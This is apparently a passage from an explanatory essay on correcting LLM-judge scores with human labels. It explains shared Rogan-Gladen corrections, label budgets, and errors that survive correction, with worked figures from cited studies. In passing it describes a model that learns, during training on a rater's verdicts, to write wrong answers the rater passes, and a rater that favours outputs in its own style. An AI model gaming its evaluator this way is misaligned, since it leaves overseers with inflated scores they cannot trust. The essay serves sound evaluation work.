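Labelling a fresh sample for every new model is expensive, so developers have a reason to measure the rater's errors once and reuse the measurements. This is safe only if the rater makes the same errors on every model's outputs.

Suppose model B is right 58% of the time, slightly less often than A. The rater's specificity is still 0.70, but its sensitivity on B's answers is 0.95, perhaps because B writes in the rater's own style and the rater has a self-preference. The rater passes 0.58 × 0.95 + 0.42 × 0.30, or 67.7%, of B's answers. Correcting that figure with the rater's error rates on A's answers gives B a score of (0.677 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or about 63%, which wrongly puts B ahead of A.

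B was already ahead before the correction, by 67.7% to 66%. When two models share one Rogan-Gladen correction, the gap between their corrected scores is

corrected gap = raw gap / J

A shared correction therefore can't change which model is ahead, as long as J is positive. It can only widen the gap between them. This undoes the shrinkage described above if the raw ranking is right, but exaggerates the error if the ranking is wrong, as it does here by widening B's false lead from 1.7 points to 2.8.

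Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Mistral Large then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler imagined a developer who already had labels for Qwen and used them to correct both models' scores. The results for biology were:

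| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Raw pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 points |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 points |

(The leads are medians from repeated resampling and don't always equal the difference between the scores.)

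The shared correction turned Gemma's real lead into a deficit of 33 points, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19, so a developer would have confidently picked the wrong model. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, which had already put Qwen ahead in the raw scores. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 then enlarged the error. Qwen's corrected score was also 14 points too low, even though the correction used Qwen's own labels. Given the error rates measured on the labelled questions, the rater should have passed about 88% of Qwen's other answers. It passed 83%, and the correction turned that five-point difference into 14 points.

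Using separate labels for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the Rogan-Gladen interval was then too wide to be useful, running from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ identified the right winner, even with the same total number of labels as the shared correction, but it overstated Gemma's lead. The overstatement was probably mostly bad luck. PPI++ relies heavily on the human labels when a rater is this poor, and Gemma seems to have done unusually well on the one-third of questions that Fiedler set aside for labelling.

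Fiedler proposes two diagnostics. The first, J, is calculated for each model and shows whether the rater is good enough for any correction to be stable. The second, ΔJ, is the difference between the two models' values of J, and it should be close to zero if they are to share a correction. Both clearly indicated problems in biology, where Gemma's J was only 0.09 and the interval for ΔJ ran from −0.46 to −0.13.

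Fiedler stresses that passing both checks doesn't make a shared correction safe. On the mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ just included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction made Gemma appear 8.9 points less accurate than Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero.

One reason is that ΔJ misses some important differences. Fiedler's formula for the bias of a shared correction is

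bias = [θ × (difference in q1) − (1 − θ) × (difference in q0)] / J

where J belongs to the model that supplied the labels. Suppose the rater is simply more lenient with model B than with A, with a sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.65 instead of 0.70. J is 0.60 for both models, so ΔJ is exactly zero, but the shared correction overrates B by 8.3 points. Self-preference could easily take this form. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, and Fiedler's checklist does ask them to report both.

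The diagnostics also need a lot of labels. In the earlier example, where only the sensitivity differed, ΔJ was 0.05. A developer would need about 3,900 labels per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. With that many labels, the developer would have no reason to share a correction between models.

The same problem can arise with a single model over time. When a developer trains a model on a rater's verdicts, the model may learn to write wrong answers that the rater passes, as happened with the human evaluators in the Wen study. If the rater's specificity fell from 0.70 to 0.50 during training while the model's true accuracy stayed at 60%, correcting with the old error rates would give a score of 73%, a false gain of 13 points.

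### How many labels to collect

The number of labels depends mostly on how precise the estimate has to be. For model A, with unlimited model ratings, a 95% margin of error of ±5 points requires about:

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 370 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 590 |
| PPI | 270 |
| PPI++ | 230 |

Lee and colleagues give a much lower number for the Rogan-Gladen correction, about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide, but their example is unusually favourable. The rater has the same error rates as here and passes 30% of answers, the share it would pass if every answer were wrong. The corrected score is therefore zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero.

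Comparing two similar models takes far more labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting the two-point difference between A and B, a developer using PPI++ would need about 5,400 human labels per model, or 9,500 with human labels alone. Labelling both models' answers to the same questions would reduce these numbers, because some questions are hard for both.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the calculation around. A developer first works out how many labels the study would need without a model rater, n*, and then how many it needs with one. As the number of model ratings grows, the requirement falls towards

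minimum labels = n* × (1 − ρ²)

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70, so the minimum is 60 human labels, and 65 are enough with 2,000 model ratings. That ρ² is optimistic for a new model, since Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed 0.50 when the rater is no better than the model it rates. With model A's ρ² of 0.385, the minimum would be 123. The developer also has to estimate ρ² from a pilot study, and an overestimate would leave the main study with too few labels.

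The answers to be labelled must be chosen at random, or at least with known probabilities. Labelling only the answers that look suspicious would make the rater seem worse than it is. Kim recommends labelling more heavily where the rater predicts human ratings poorly. Suppose half of 1,000 ratings are on a topic where ρ² is 0.8 and half are on one where it is 0.3. Matching the precision of 200 human labels alone takes at least 94 labels, with 33 on the first topic and 61 on the second. Sampling both topics at the same rate would take about 101, so varying the rate saves only about 7%. In the cases Kim examined, the saving was at most about 13%. A careless split can require many more labels. For example, 150 on the first topic and 45 on the second give the same precision as the 94.

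For the Rogan-Gladen correction, Lee and colleagues divide labels between correct and incorrect answers instead. They label about ten of each, estimate the two error rates, and then label more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty. For model A, the best split is close to equal and saves only a few percent compared with a random sample. This split is also hard to arrange, because nobody knows whether an answer is correct until someone labels it.

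Sometimes it is better not to use the model's ratings. Arawjo's package reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo suggests that a rater is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Model A's rater is just below the higher threshold. The stronger model's rater has a ρ² of about 0.17, which is below the lower threshold, even though it agrees with the truth 85% of the time. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when J is low or clearly differs between models, instead of picking whichever correction gives the most attractive result.

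The same calculation shows how well a small audit could check Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development. If outside evaluators regraded 100 randomly chosen tasks, their labels alone would give a margin of error of about ±9 points. PPI++ might reduce this to about ±7 if Anthropic's raters were as informative as the rater in the example. That margin would be narrow enough to expose a gross exaggeration, but too wide to confirm the 26% figure.

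### Errors that remain after the correction

All these methods move the score towards the human labels, so they can't remove errors in those labels. Suppose the labellers wrongly pass one in ten of model A's incorrect answers. They then pass 64% of its answers instead of 60%, and the corrected score converges on 64% as more labels are added.

Labels influenced by the rater's own verdicts also distort the correction. If labellers adopt those verdicts in 40% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, they pass 62.4% of model A's answers instead of 60%, and PPI gives the same wrong score. The interval around that score gets narrower because the labels now match the ratings more closely.

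Adjusting for a known bias can fail for a related reason. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes a rater's preference for long answers. The adjustment helped on LLM-Bar, where the human labels didn't favor longer answers. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people had given longer summaries higher scores, and the adjustment made the rater worse at finding the best ones. This result doesn't show whether the longer summaries were better or the people shared the rater's bias.

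Correcting the totals also doesn't change the individual verdicts. The rater still passes 66 of every 100 answers from model A, and the developer doesn't know which 12 of those 66 are wrong. Corrected totals are enough for comparing models on a benchmark, but they don't help someone who uses the verdicts to train a model or decide which outputs to block.

Dorner and colleagues note that the same mathematics applies to any biased rater, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. A developer could therefore use a small number of expert labels to correct crowdworkers' ratings, as it would a model's. But the correction needs accurate labels, and scalable oversight concerns tasks where even experts may be unreliable. For those tasks, a developer could measure the rater's errors on problems whose answers are already known. The correction would then work only if the rater made the same errors on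 the problems that nobody can check. The biology test shows how much can go wrong when error rates differ, even between just two models answering the same questions.
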